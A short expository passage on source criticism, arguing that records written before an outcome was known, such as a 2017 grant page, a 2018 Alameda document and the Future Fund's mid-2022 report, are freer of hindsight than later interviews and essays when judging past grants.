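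When a document was written can matter more than which side its writer was on. The 2017 grant page, the 2018 Alameda document and the Future Fund's mid-2022 report were written before anyone knew how things would turn out, so hindsight could not have influenced them. Interviews given after a disaster and essays written after a successful prediction may reflect hindsight. Historians will often need records released because of a scandal to find out who lied or who was warned. To judge whether a grant was sensible, it is usually better to start with what the funder wrote when making it, and many of those explanations have been on public websites for years.
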